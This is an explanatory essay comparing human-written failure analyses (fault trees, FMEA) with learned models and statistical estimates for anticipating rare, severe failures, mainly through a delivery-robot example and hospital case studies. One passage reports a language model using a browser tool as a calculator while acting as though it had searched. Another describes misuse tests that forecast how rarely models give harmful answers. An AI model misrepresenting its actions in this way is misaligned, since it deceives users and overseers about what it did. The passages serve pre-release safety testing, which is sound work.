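# Human-designed test scenarios and models learned from limited data: which anticipates rare, severe failures?

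## What it means to anticipate a rare failure

Before people depend on a machine, a computer program or a medical procedure, someone usually tries to work out how it could fail. Designers (engineers, operators or outside specialists) can think through what might go wrong and write test scenarios, which are specified situations in which testers run the system to see whether it fails. Analysts can also fit a model to data from past operation and use it to predict failures or search for them.

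Human-designed scenarios and learned models both tend to catch frequent failures. Rare, severe failures are harder to anticipate because the data contain few or no examples and designers may never have seen one. Researchers have seldom compared the two approaches on the same system, so most results compare one of them with something else, such as random testing, a second model, or a list of later accidents.

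The two approaches can also be combined. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers tests for automated driving, divides the sources of scenarios into expert knowledge and data, and says that each makes up for limits in the other. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) presents a tool that builds test scenarios from past failure reports, so nobody has to set their parameters by hand.

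### A delivery robot with 5,000 trips

Suppose a company uses small wheeled robots to deliver restaurant meals along city pavements. It has logged 5,000 trips, and in 20 of them a remote operator had to rescue the robot. Nobody was hurt. The company now plans a fleet that will make a million trips. Its historical record is all the data it has when it assesses that plan, including sensor logs, operator interventions, test results and incident reports.

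Real robots of this kind have had accidents that probably could not have been predicted from such a short record. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) describes two crashes into glass bus shelters in Chicago in March 2026. In the first, a Serve Robotics robot drove through a pane that all three of its sensor systems had failed to detect, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* also reports. Two days later, a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter. Coco said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had decided to steer around a post by going through the shelter.

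The harm was much the same both times, but the failure causes differed. A failure cause is the condition or chain of events that makes a system fail. A designer who writes "the robot breaks a pane of glass" has foreseen the harm but has not identified a cause, which might involve sensors or operators. Coco said its robots had covered more than a million miles of deliveries before this first incident of its kind. A cause that rare would very likely not occur in 5,000 trips, which would make it an unseen cause, meaning one absent from the historical record.

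### Naming a cause, triggering it, counting it

"Anticipate" can mean three different things, and the most familiar is naming the cause in advance. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a common procedure for this, a team lists how each step of a process could fail and with what effect. For the robot, the steps might be loading the meal, following the pavement, crossing a road and handing the meal over. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the control structure instead. As *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it, analysts model the controllers, sensors, actuators, human operators and surroundings, then look for control actions that could be unsafe. An operator's command to drive through a bus shelter would be one.

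Another way to anticipate a failure is to build a test that triggers it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this falsification. Let x be a sequence of disturbances in the robot's surroundings (a pedestrian steps out, the light changes), f(x) the resulting course of events, and ψ a safety property that people have specified, such as "the robot never touches a solid object". Falsification means finding an x for which f(x) violates ψ, which doesn't require knowing beforehand why the system fails there.

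The remaining sense is estimating how often the failure will occur. This requires an input distribution, which is the range of situations testers draw from and the probability of each. For the robot, it would cover streets, hours, weather and crowds in the proportions the fleet will meet. The failure probability is the chance that f(x) violates ψ when x is drawn from this distribution. The simplest way to estimate it is random testing, in which testers run the system on situations drawn at random from the distribution and count the failures. This is slow when failures are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, note that a carmaker who wants reasonable confidence in a crash rate below one in a hundred million miles must drive at least a hundred million miles.

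A method can anticipate failures in one sense but not in the others. Searches for a failing case tend to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Finding one crash in a simulator doesn't establish how common such crashes are or what else could go wrong.

Tests of language models show the same gap between finding a failure and estimating how often it occurs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes conversations users had with an earlier OpenAI model, cuts each one off after a user's message, generates the next reply with a newer model and audits the results. Applied in hindsight to GPT-5.1, the method would have exposed a new misbehaviour before release, in which the model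 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For the later GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of this misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations, but the measured rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The paper attributes most of the error to differences between the replay set-up and the live product.

### How far a cause lies from the record

Rare causes differ in how much trace they leave in past data. For the company with 5,000 trips, three classes are worth keeping apart:

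- Causes recorded a few times. On three trips the robot's wheels slipped on wet leaves at a dropped kerb, and it slid into the road.
- Causes with no instance in the record that resemble something in it. The robot has twice braked late in front of a glass shop door. It has never met a bus shelter just after rain. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, explained after the Chicago crashes that winter dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect, while a rainstorm can leave it transparent.
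- Causes with no instance and no resemblance to anything recorded. Every rescue so far involved sensors or wheels. Then the robot's electronics die while it is crossing a railway line.

The railway case resembles a real accident. FOX Business' *SEE IT* reports that a train in Miami hit a stalled Coco robot on 15 January 2026, after what the company called a rare hardware failure. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *On the Rails*, Coco stressed that its robots had been crossing the same tracks several times a day and had worked in the city for over a year. An analyst could not have learned from those uneventful crossings what a stall at that spot would look like.

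The bus shelter and the railway line both involve unseen causes. The international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* makes a similar distinction for cars, with one chapter on evaluating known scenarios and another on unknown ones. For a fitted model, it also matters how closely a new case resembles the data, and that depends on what the model measures. A model that counts past rescues on each street has no data for a new street, but one that uses camera images may treat a shelter there much like a shop door in its data.

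### What learned methods do with the data

A learned failure predictor is a model fitted to past outcomes that estimates how likely a system is to fail in a given situation. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) describes one for wheeled robots, with the learning split into two stages because serious failures were scarce. In the first stage, a network learned where the robot's distance estimates go wrong, which has plentiful examples because an extra depth camera can label them automatically. The second stage used logs of operator interventions to learn which of those errors lead to a navigation failure.

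The researchers tested the predictor in a simulated city it had not trained on. They compared its predictions with what happened when the robot drove each stretch of road 50 times. It correctly predicted more than 70% of failures, and most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from the training examples. They also tested it on a real robot that was sent on 20 tasks around one floor of a building. Route planning with the predictor avoided all nine catastrophic failures, while a planner that only counted past failures at each place avoided five.

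A flexible model trained on only a handful of failures can overfit to their accidental details. Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, using as little data as a single failed drone flight. They wanted to explain failures after they happened, and distinguished this from research in which simulation can generate as many new failures as the analyst wants.

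Guided search belongs to that other kind of research. A model's output determines which situations to run next, so the search produces new data as it proceeds. A continuous score often determines which runs to pursue, such as the smallest gap between the robot's body and any solid object during a run. A run with a gap of two centimetres is a near-failure. The search tries variations on that run, keeps those that shrink the gap, and continues until the gap reaches zero. Uesato and colleagues had only a yes-or-no signal, so they trained a failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same system. They then drew many starting situations at random, ran the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated the process. According to *SPHINX* (2026), simulation allows stress tests of driving software outside the range of naturally observed data. A company could therefore search among rain-wet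 shelters without having recorded one, provided that its simulator renders wet glass as the real sensors would detect it.

A tail forecast estimates how severe the worst cases in a large deployment will be by extrapolating from the highest scores in a small test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, introduced the version in use for language models. They gave every test query a score that rises with the probability of a harmful answer, took the ten highest scores, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score:

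log S(s) ≈ a·s + b, and so the score that one case in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a.

Here S(s) is the fraction of cases scoring above s, and a is negative. For the robot, suppose that one trip in 500 scores above 5 on a danger scale and one in 5,000 scores above 6. Each tenfold step in rarity adds one point, so extending the line gives one trip in 500,000 scoring above 8. If a score of 8 means a collision, the company has a warning even though no test trip ended in one.

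Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against queries they had held back. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. They also found that fitting a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the worst query in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for fitting a line through the top ten.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain that the line works only if the tail stays straight out to deployment scale and the test set includes the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they found that the forecast was lower than the highest score among held-out prompts for all eleven language models they tested. Even an accurate forecast does not identify a cause, so the company cannot tell from the figure of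 8 whether to worry about glass or leaves.

Of these methods, only the learned failure predictor relies entirely on past data. Guided search generates new runs, and a tail forecast can start from a newly drawn test set and extrapolate beyond its worst case. But in all of these methods, people still choose the input distribution and define what counts as a failure.

| Study | Situations that people chose | What people counted as failure |
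|---|---|---|
| Rabiee and colleagues | Random navigation tasks among obstacles in selected sites and simulated streets | Collisions and other states beyond rescue; separately, getting stuck until someone intervenes |
| Uesato and colleagues | Race tracks from a generator; standing poses of a simulated humanoid | Any contact with a wall; head below a set height |
| Jones and colleagues (misuse tests) | Machine-written queries about 19 dangerous substances | An answer containing specified harmful text or a key word from it |

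Uesato and colleagues went further and searched only within the distribution on which the system had trained. A robot company that searched only within a distribution of dry streets would never find the wet shelter, however good its search method.

### The two arguments

The argument for learned methods turns on what designers do not think of.

1. A hand-written test scenario exists only if someone thought of the situation.
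2. Designers omit causes without noticing, and a list with a gap in it looks like a complete list. Kumar said of delivery robots that academics like himself find it really hard to predict what will go wrong. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of companies that test automated driving, called rare and previously unseen situations difficult to anticipate and reported no established method for telling when their scenarios cover enough.
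3. Data-driven methods reach some of what designers omit, because they pick out situations by a rule that does not depend on anyone having imagined the cause. Corso and colleagues recommend falsification for discovering failure modes nobody knew of, and the replayed conversations would have exposed the calculator trick without a test written for it.
4. Learned methods are therefore more likely to anticipate the rare failures that matter most, the ones missing from everybody's list.

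Defenders of designers start from what the data lack.

1. Rare causes are mostly absent from a short record. A cause that strikes once in 50,000 trips will probably not appear in 5,000, though a fleet making a million trips should expect it about 20 times.
2. A fitted model cannot represent what is absent. Schwarzer and Niekum make the point for forecasts: if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster that observes only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. Uesato and colleagues concede that their method is insufficient when a system's failures look nothing like those of its weaker versions.
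3. People can reason from how the system works to a failure that nobody has recorded. An engineer who knows that a depth sensor relies on light coming back from a surface can predict trouble with clean glass before any robot has hit some. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is applying the same kind of reasoning to the remedy: sound does not pass through glass, so an ultrasonic sensor should detect the pane.
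4. When past data are few, designers are therefore more likely to anticipate rare and severe causes.

The premises in both lists could all be true. The conclusions conflict only because each side relies on unstated estimates of how much designers leave out, how much of that a model recovers, and how often reasoning from mechanism identifies the right cause in time.

Neither argument covers shared misses, the failure causes that both methods tend to overlook. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that when one of the robot's sensors fails, the others usually catch it, and that the West Town crash was unusual because all three failed together. For the company with 5,000 trips, such a joint failure could easily be a shared miss. Engineers who trust the backup sensors have little reason to list it, and a model trained only on trips where at least one sensor caught every obstacle has no example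 of it.

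## What designers list and what they leave out

Engineers usually follow a set procedure to list the causes of failure before deciding which ones deserve a test or a safeguard. Two procedures are widely used. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from a failure of the whole system and works back to its causes. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works forward from the steps of a process.

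### From a known system to a list of causes

A fault tree begins with the failure that the analyst wants to prevent, called the top event. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* describes how the analyst works down from there, explaining each event by more detailed events and stopping at failures of single components, called basic events. The levels are connected by gates. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means that they must all occur together.

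For the delivery robot, let the top event be "the robot drives through a pane of glass". An engineer might reason that this happens if the remote operator steers it through (O), or if three different sensors (A, B and C) all miss the pane. With + for OR and · for AND, the tree is

top event = O + A·B·C.

*Fault Tree Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Nottingham, defines a minimal cut set as a necessary and sufficient list of component failures that cause the system to fail. The robot's tree has two, {O} and {A, B, C}, so one bad decision by an operator is enough to cause a failure, while the sensors have to fail together. The slides also show two trees with different layouts and the same minimal cut sets, so engineers can draw a tree differently and still agree about what could go wrong.

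The tree also gives a probability if the analyst can supply one for each basic event. When the basic events are independent and rare,

P(top event) ≈ P(O) + P(A)·P(B)·P(C).

Suppose each sensor misses one pane in 100. The formula gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three miss the same pane. But suppose also that one pane in 1,000 is so clean and wet that no sensor on the robot can detect it. The real chance of a joint miss is about a thousand times what the formula gives. The correct tree needs another basic event, G, for such glass, and another minimal cut set, {G}, but checking the algebra would not reveal that G is missing.

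Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single event damages several systems at once. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give an example in *Facts vs. Fears*. The designers of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had not separated the electrical cables that controlled its safety systems, so one fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core.

FMEA takes a different route to a list. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, set out the usual steps:

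1. The organisation chooses a process, usually a high-risk one.
2. It recruits a team from several professions.
3. The team draws the process as a flowchart and identifies the failures that can occur, with their causes and effects.
4. The team scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number.
5. The team recommends actions.

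A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice. For the robot, one entry might be that its electronics fail while it is crossing a railway and a train arrives. A severity of 9, a probability of 2 and a detectability of 9 give a risk priority number of 162. Because a team usually considers one failure at a time, it can more easily overlook combinations, such as three sensors missing the same pane of glass. But going through the process step by step makes the team consider the railway crossing, which an analyst who started from broken glass would have no reason to do.

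Both procedures can start before there is any historical record. According to the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, fault trees have the benefit of letting an analyst find possible reliability problems before the detailed drawings are finished, and they can include human causes as well as hardware. The robot company could have drawn its tree before the first of its 5,000 trips. It needs data to calculate probabilities, and without data someone has to estimate them.

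A minimal cut set identifies the conditions testers need to create, but it may describe them too vaguely to be useful. For {A, B, C}, testers could switch off all three sensors and send the robot towards a pane of glass, but they already know it would hit the glass. For {G}, they would leave the sensors on and set up a clean, wet pane in dull light, without knowing whether the robot would hit it. Designers learn more from a test when they can describe the physical cause more precisely.

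### A car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied whether people notice when something like G is missing from a tree. They chose a failure that most adults know something about, a car that won't start. A car's starting system is also a realistic subject for a fault tree. *Use of Fault Tree Analysis for Automotive Reliability and Safety Analysis* (2003), from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses it as its worked example.

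The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered all other problems. Most of the named branches had long lists of specific causes, including a package on the front seat that drained the battery of certain 1974 models.

The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because the car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch accounted for. One group of 93 saw the full tree, a second group of 29 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third group of 26 saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers told every group that the chart had a category for other problems because the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

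Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of car failures to starting, ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without those three branches. Cars would still fail in those ways, so if this group had fully allowed for the missing branches, it would have attributed 46.8% of failures to "all other problems". It attributed 14%.

Fischhoff and colleagues then repeated the exercise with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The numbers below come from Slovic and colleagues' account two years later. The last column divides the rise in "all other problems" by the share that the missing branches held in the full tree.

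| Who judged, and what was missing | "All other", full tree | "All other", pruned tree | Full adjustment | Part of the missing share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

People shifted most of the omitted branches' share of failures to the branches they could still see. Students, for example, attributed 26% of failures to the battery when they saw the full chart, and 43% when it left out starting, ignition and mischief.

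Slovic and colleagues described the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which seems a little harsh. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and the students moved 16%. Experience may therefore have helped a good deal, although groups of 13 and 16 are too small to determine how much. Even so, the mechanics were experts on a very familiar machine, and they lost sight of its entire ignition system and made less than half of the correction.

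A second study by the same researchers replicated the result. More importantly for safety, it also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged failures to start, from all causes combined, to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. An incomplete list can apparently make the whole system look more reliable, as well as shift blame among the listed causes.

The experiment compared people's estimates only with those of other people, who had seen the full tree. Nobody checked the estimates against the records of a garage or a breakdown service, so the full tree may have led people to exaggerate minor causes. Support theory, a later account of how people judge probability, allows for this. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so an event seems more likely when somebody spells out the ways it could happen. On that view, the two groups gave different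 answers because they read different descriptions, and only outside data could show whose answer was better.

The participants also judged a list that somebody else had written, so the results support the claim that people fail to notice gaps in a list but don't show how many gaps designers leave. The missing branches were common causes, and participants who saw them attributed between 38% and 53% of failures to them in total. If mechanics under-adjust when the ignition system is left off the list, they seem unlikely to notice the omission of a cause that occurs once in 50,000 starts, but the experiment did not test that.

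### Why people overlook the gaps

Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found the effect again among managers, and reduced it by having causes added to the tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, then tested three explanations for it, which have quite different implications for people who write test scenarios.

One possible explanation was availability, the tendency to judge an event likely when examples of it are easy to recall or imagine. A reader who sees "battery" and "fuel" thinks of flat batteries and empty tanks, but not of ignition coils. If this is the explanation, people underestimate the missing causes because they don't think of them.

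Ambiguity between branches would be a less worrying explanation. A loose cable between the battery and the starter motor could belong to either the battery branch or the "starting system" branch. When the "starting system" branch is removed, a reader may count the loose cable as a battery problem, so their estimate still includes it under another heading. Such relabelling could account for some of the battery's increase from 26% to 43%.

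The remaining possible explanation was credibility. Students may assume that whoever drew an official-looking chart included every important branch, so "all other problems" must be small. That would be a reasonable inference from a misleading chart. But this explanation would have little bearing on designers who draw their own trees, because they aren't relying on someone else's chart.

Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story accompanying a fault tree. They separately observed people generating causes, to isolate availability, and sorting causes into categories, to assess ambiguity. They concluded that biased availability broadly threatens estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity adds to the problem when a tree's designers cannot eliminate it. People had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but these explained none of the underestimate.

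Drawing its own tree therefore does not protect the robot company from availability. Its engineers would list the causes that come to mind, then judge how much they had left out, also by what comes to mind. Asking them for more causes before they make any estimates, an approach similar to Dubé-Rioux and Russo's remedy, should help with causes they know about and have momentarily forgotten, but not with causes they don't know about.

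Availability also weakens the contrast between designers who reason from mechanism and models that depend on past data, because what comes to mind depends largely on what has happened before. Slovic and colleagues cite Kates's 1962 research on people who lived on flood plains. Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought they should worry about, and Kates thought that flood control was hard to improve largely because people could not imagine a flood that had not yet happened. These people were, in effect, extrapolating badly from a short record. However, they had no fault tree or flowchart, procedures that are meant to prompt people to think beyond that record. Judging how well these procedures do so requires looking at lists that professionals have written.

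Experts also struggle to put numbers on the failures they list. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) is part of a training programme in quantitative risk assessment, where the analyst wants a probability for the top event as well as a set of causes. If data are scarce, the probabilities rest partly on judgement. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. The engineers had identified the failure and understood its mechanism, but they were much too confident about the height at which it would occur.

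### Professional lists and incident reports

Two British studies compared FMEA lists with incidents that staff reported from the same kind of work. Shebl and colleagues examined the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin at two large teaching hospitals in one English health trust. In 2009 a team at each hospital carried out its own FMEA of how staff prescribe, administer and monitor the drugs.

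The teams understood the process well. A researcher followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks, watched nurses prepare and give the drugs, and drew a separate flowchart. Its main steps matched those the teams had drawn. So if the teams missed something, it was probably not because they didn't know how the wards worked.

The researchers then searched the trust's database for incidents between January 2006 and January 2009. Of the 52 reports that involved either drug, 22 met the criteria for the comparison. The researchers excluded continuous infusions, for example, because the teams had left them out of their discussions. Thirteen of the 22 incidents, or 59%, were of types that the teams had listed. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most common incident in the record, which accounted for seven of the other nine. In the remaining two, someone had prescribed the wrong route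 for the drug.

Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 staff who had not joined the teams for a second opinion. Only three replied, all of them senior doctors. One pointed out that the two teams had left out important failures, such as failures to check for allergies or to record the patient's weight and age. Three replies are too few to estimate how many other failures the teams missed.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) reports a similar comparison for lung radiotherapy at a cancer centre in north-west England. A physicist first listed 34 failure modes, or ways a step can fail, drawing on earlier risk assessments and his own understanding of the process. The team of two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers then removed two and added four, leaving 36. The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time.

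The centre treated 750 lung patients with the technique in two years, and its staff reported 38 relevant incidents. The list covered 25 of them, or 66%. The 13 that it did not cover were:

- six delays in the process;
- three problems with appointment times;
- two cases in which staff did not take a required weekly image;
- one patient whom nobody told about a change in the aim of the treatment;
- one technical fault in the planning software.

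Gilmore and Rowbottom point to a similar result by Yang and colleagues, whose FMEA of another form of radiotherapy missed 13 of 33 incidents.

In the hospital and radiotherapy studies, professional teams anticipated roughly six in ten reported incidents. But if the 22 antibiotic incidents were a random sample, coverage of 59% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 77%. The lists look considerably better when measured by missing causes instead of missed incidents. Seven of the nine missed antibiotic incidents involved omitted doses, so one extra line about these would have raised coverage to 20 of 22. Similarly, Gilmore and Rowbottom needed only four new entries when they revised their list in light of the incidents.

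Neither comparison strictly tested a forecast. The antibiotic incidents had all happened by January 2009, and the teams met that year and worked in the hospitals where the incidents had happened. The radiotherapy staff were assessing a service that was already running. Some members may have known of the incidents from their own work, which should have helped them. This makes the omissions more surprising, and some of the hits may reflect memory more than foresight.

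At least 15 of the 22 incidents missing from the two sets of lists concerned something that staff did late or failed to do, such as giving a dose, taking a scan or having a plan ready. Gilmore and Rowbottom noticed that their own discussions had concentrated on mistaken actions, with little attention to inaction and delay. They suspect that the scoring system contributed, because a team that has to score the severity of every failure looks for consequences it can measure. A delay may distress a patient without measurably affecting the outcome of treatment.

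A consistent blind spot is easier to correct than a random one. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest that teams ask, for every step, what ensures that somebody performs it at all. The robot company could do the same, since its engineers might readily list "the operator steers the robot into a shelter" but forget "the robot asks for help and no operator answers".

Of the incidents, the software fault comes closest to a rare, unseen cause. It produced a treatment plan that the machine could not deliver, so nobody was harmed. The manufacturer investigated and classed the fault as rare and unpredictable. The team had already listed undeliverable plans as a failure, but the only causes it gave were human error and unrealistic requests from oncologists. A test based on that list would have checked whether planners could produce an undeliverable plan, and would have missed the software fault. Gilmore and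 Rowbottom added a separate entry for the fault after the incident.

### Severe failures that have not happened

Almost everything in the two incident records was mild. In the antibiotic study, staff had rated the incidents that matched the list as causing no harm or minor harm. The radiotherapy centre's 38 reports covered 17 departures from procedure, 17 near misses and four minor radiation incidents, and none described harm to a patient. The incidents that the lists missed were also mostly minor. Gilmore and Rowbottom report that the incidents their team had not anticipated scored below 3 on average for severity, and Yang and colleagues found the same.

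The lists, by contrast, included many serious failures. Most of the antibiotic failures that the researchers matched to incidents had severity scores between 5 and 7, and three scored 8, which stood for a major injury. The radiotherapy team gave the maximum severity score of 10 to treating the wrong patient and to outlining the wrong site for radiation. An analyst with only the two years of incident reports would have had no case of serious harm to learn from, while the team listed several ways it could occur.

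The teams put their effort into severe failures and neglected mild ones, which is arguably the right priority and gives defenders of human designers some encouragement. But there are good reasons not to treat this as evidence that the teams anticipate rare, severe causes well.

A severe failure that is listed but never occurs could be a good prediction of something that has not happened yet, a hazard that existing safeguards have eliminated, or a mistake. Incident records cannot distinguish between these. The radiotherapy centre, for example, checks each patient's identity in two stages before treatment, and the better the checks work, the less evidence there will be that the danger was real. Some entries also required little imagination, because treating the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body is a notorious medical error. Gilmore and Rowbottom compare these entries to NHS England's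 published list of "never events", and the team may have known about such errors from other hospitals' records.

The studies lack a set of actual severe failures, which researchers would need to check how many of the causes had been listed beforehand. A failure that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear among 750 patients. A centre that treats 350 lung patients a year would wait almost 30 years, on average, to see one. Researchers would have to collect finalized lists from many centres and then follow all the centres for years.

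Incident reports are also incomplete. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospital reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patient records. At the radiotherapy centre, physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports and doctors filed none. Some listed failures that are absent from the records may well have happened without anyone reporting them, and the lists may have missed other unreported incidents. The figures of 59% and 66% therefore measure how well the lists matched what staff chose to report.

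Accident investigations do supply severe cases, and Slovic and colleagues collected several in which experts had missed a possible cause of disaster. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems, partly because of poor training and a badly designed control room. In both cases, as at Browns Ferry, the trouble came from how parts of the system affected one another, which is what a list of separate component failures captures worst. But these cases came to attention because something went badly wrong. There is no matching collection of disasters that engineers foresaw and prevented, so nobody can work out from these cases what share of severe causes experts miss.

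Designers may never test a severe cause of failure, even when they foresee it. The radiotherapy team scored "wrong patient at the first treatment session" at 10 for severity, 2 for probability and 2 for detectability. The product, 40, placed it 31st out of 36. An unnecessary decision to coach a patient's breathing during treatment ranked first, with 400. It scored only 5 for severity but was common and very hard to detect. A positioning error of less than five millimetres, with a severity of 4, came fourth.

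Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying the scores because they are only rankings. A severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4, so the product has no clear meaning. Multiplication also makes the effect of an extra point of severity depend on the other scores. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 has the same product, 192, as one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity to each raises the milder failure's product to 256 but the more severe one's to only 216.

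As an alternative to multiplying the three scores, Gilmore and Rowbottom subtracted one from each and wrote the digits side by side, with severity first. "Wrong patient" became 911 and moved into the top ten. Only four of the new top ten had been in the old one. The team knew the same things about the hazard under both systems, but if it had only had time to test the entries with the ten highest risk priority numbers, it would not have tested "wrong patient".

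## How many failure causes a short record can contain

Defenders of human designers start by assuming that most rare causes are absent from a short historical record. Elementary probability lets analysts calculate fairly exactly how often this happens and estimate how much is missing, but it doesn't let them identify what is missing.

### The chance that a cause is missing

Suppose that some cause makes the delivery robot fail on a fraction p of its trips, and that trips are independent of one another. The cause stays away from any one trip with probability 1 − p, so the chance that it is absent from a record of N trips is

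P(absent) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

A cause that produces a failure once in 10,000 trips has about a 61% chance (0.9999^5,000) of not appearing in a record of 5,000 trips. If the robot has twenty such causes, about twelve of them will be missing from the record. Over the fleet's planned million trips, each of those twelve should occur about 100 times, for a total of about 1,200 failures with no precedent in the company's data.

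| How often the cause strikes | Chance that it is absent from 5,000 trips | Expected failures in a million trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 0.7% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 37% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 100 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 90% | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 1 |

A cause rarer than about one in 7,200 trips is more likely than not to be missing from the record. The premise is therefore right for the causes that matter here, but a short record includes more of the fairly rare causes, around one in 5,000, than it misses. Extending the record helps slowly, because the company would need about 30,000 trips to have a 95% chance of recording a one-in-10,000 cause at least once.

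### What zero failures can establish

Nobody was hurt in the 5,000 trips. The absence formula can also be used to find the highest probability of injury, p, that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record over N trips. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) sets out the derivation. With 95% confidence, then, the robot injures somebody on fewer than 3 in 5,000 trips, though a rate of 3 in 5,000 would still produce about 600 injuries in a million trips.

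The bound covers injuries from all causes combined, so it is the same whether one cause leads to an injury once in 1,700 trips or 600 causes each lead to one once in a million trips. Engineers could remove the danger from a single cause with one repair if they identified it, but repairing one of 600 causes would reduce the danger only slightly.

Painsky gives an example in which people do have a list of what could be missing. In 2006 New Zealand's health ministry reported 58 new cancer cases among Māori women and girls under 30. The ministry's study distinguished 75 types of cancer, and only 37 occurred among the 58 cases. The absence of the other 38 doesn't show that this group is safe from them. Doctors know about those types from other patients, but an analyst who had only the 58 cases could not have named them. Even the list of 75 was incomplete, because Painsky notes that there are many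 more types of cancer.

A bound that covers every unseen cause at once is looser than a bound on one cause chosen in advance. The standard correction for k causes replaces 3/N with −log(0.05/k)/N. With 20 possible causes and 5,000 trips, the company could be confident only that no unseen cause occurs more often than about once in 830 trips. It would also have to know k, which is hard when some causes may be ones nobody has thought of. Painsky derives a bound that doesn't depend on k, which for 5,000 trips is about one in 540.

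### Estimating the unseen share from the causes seen once

Failures that have occurred contain more information than an empty record. Suppose the company keeps going to 7,500 trips and its rescues rise from 20 to 30. Engineers sort them into 14 types of cause. Nine types occurred once, three occurred twice, and the two commonest account for the other 15 rescues. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations:

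share of future failures with an unseen cause ≈ 9/30 = 30%.

The twenty one-in-10,000 causes show why this works. In 5,000 trips, about twelve of them stay unseen, and together they cause failures on about 0.12% of trips. The expected number that occur exactly once is 20 × 5,000 × (1/10,000) × 0.9999^4,999, or about six, and dividing six by 5,000 gives an estimate of 0.12% as well. In general, over N trips, a cause of probability p contributes on average p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the estimate and p(1 − p)^N to the true total probability of unseen causes. For a rare cause these are almost equal. Because this holds for each cause separately, the analyst does not need to know how many causes exist or how rare each one is.

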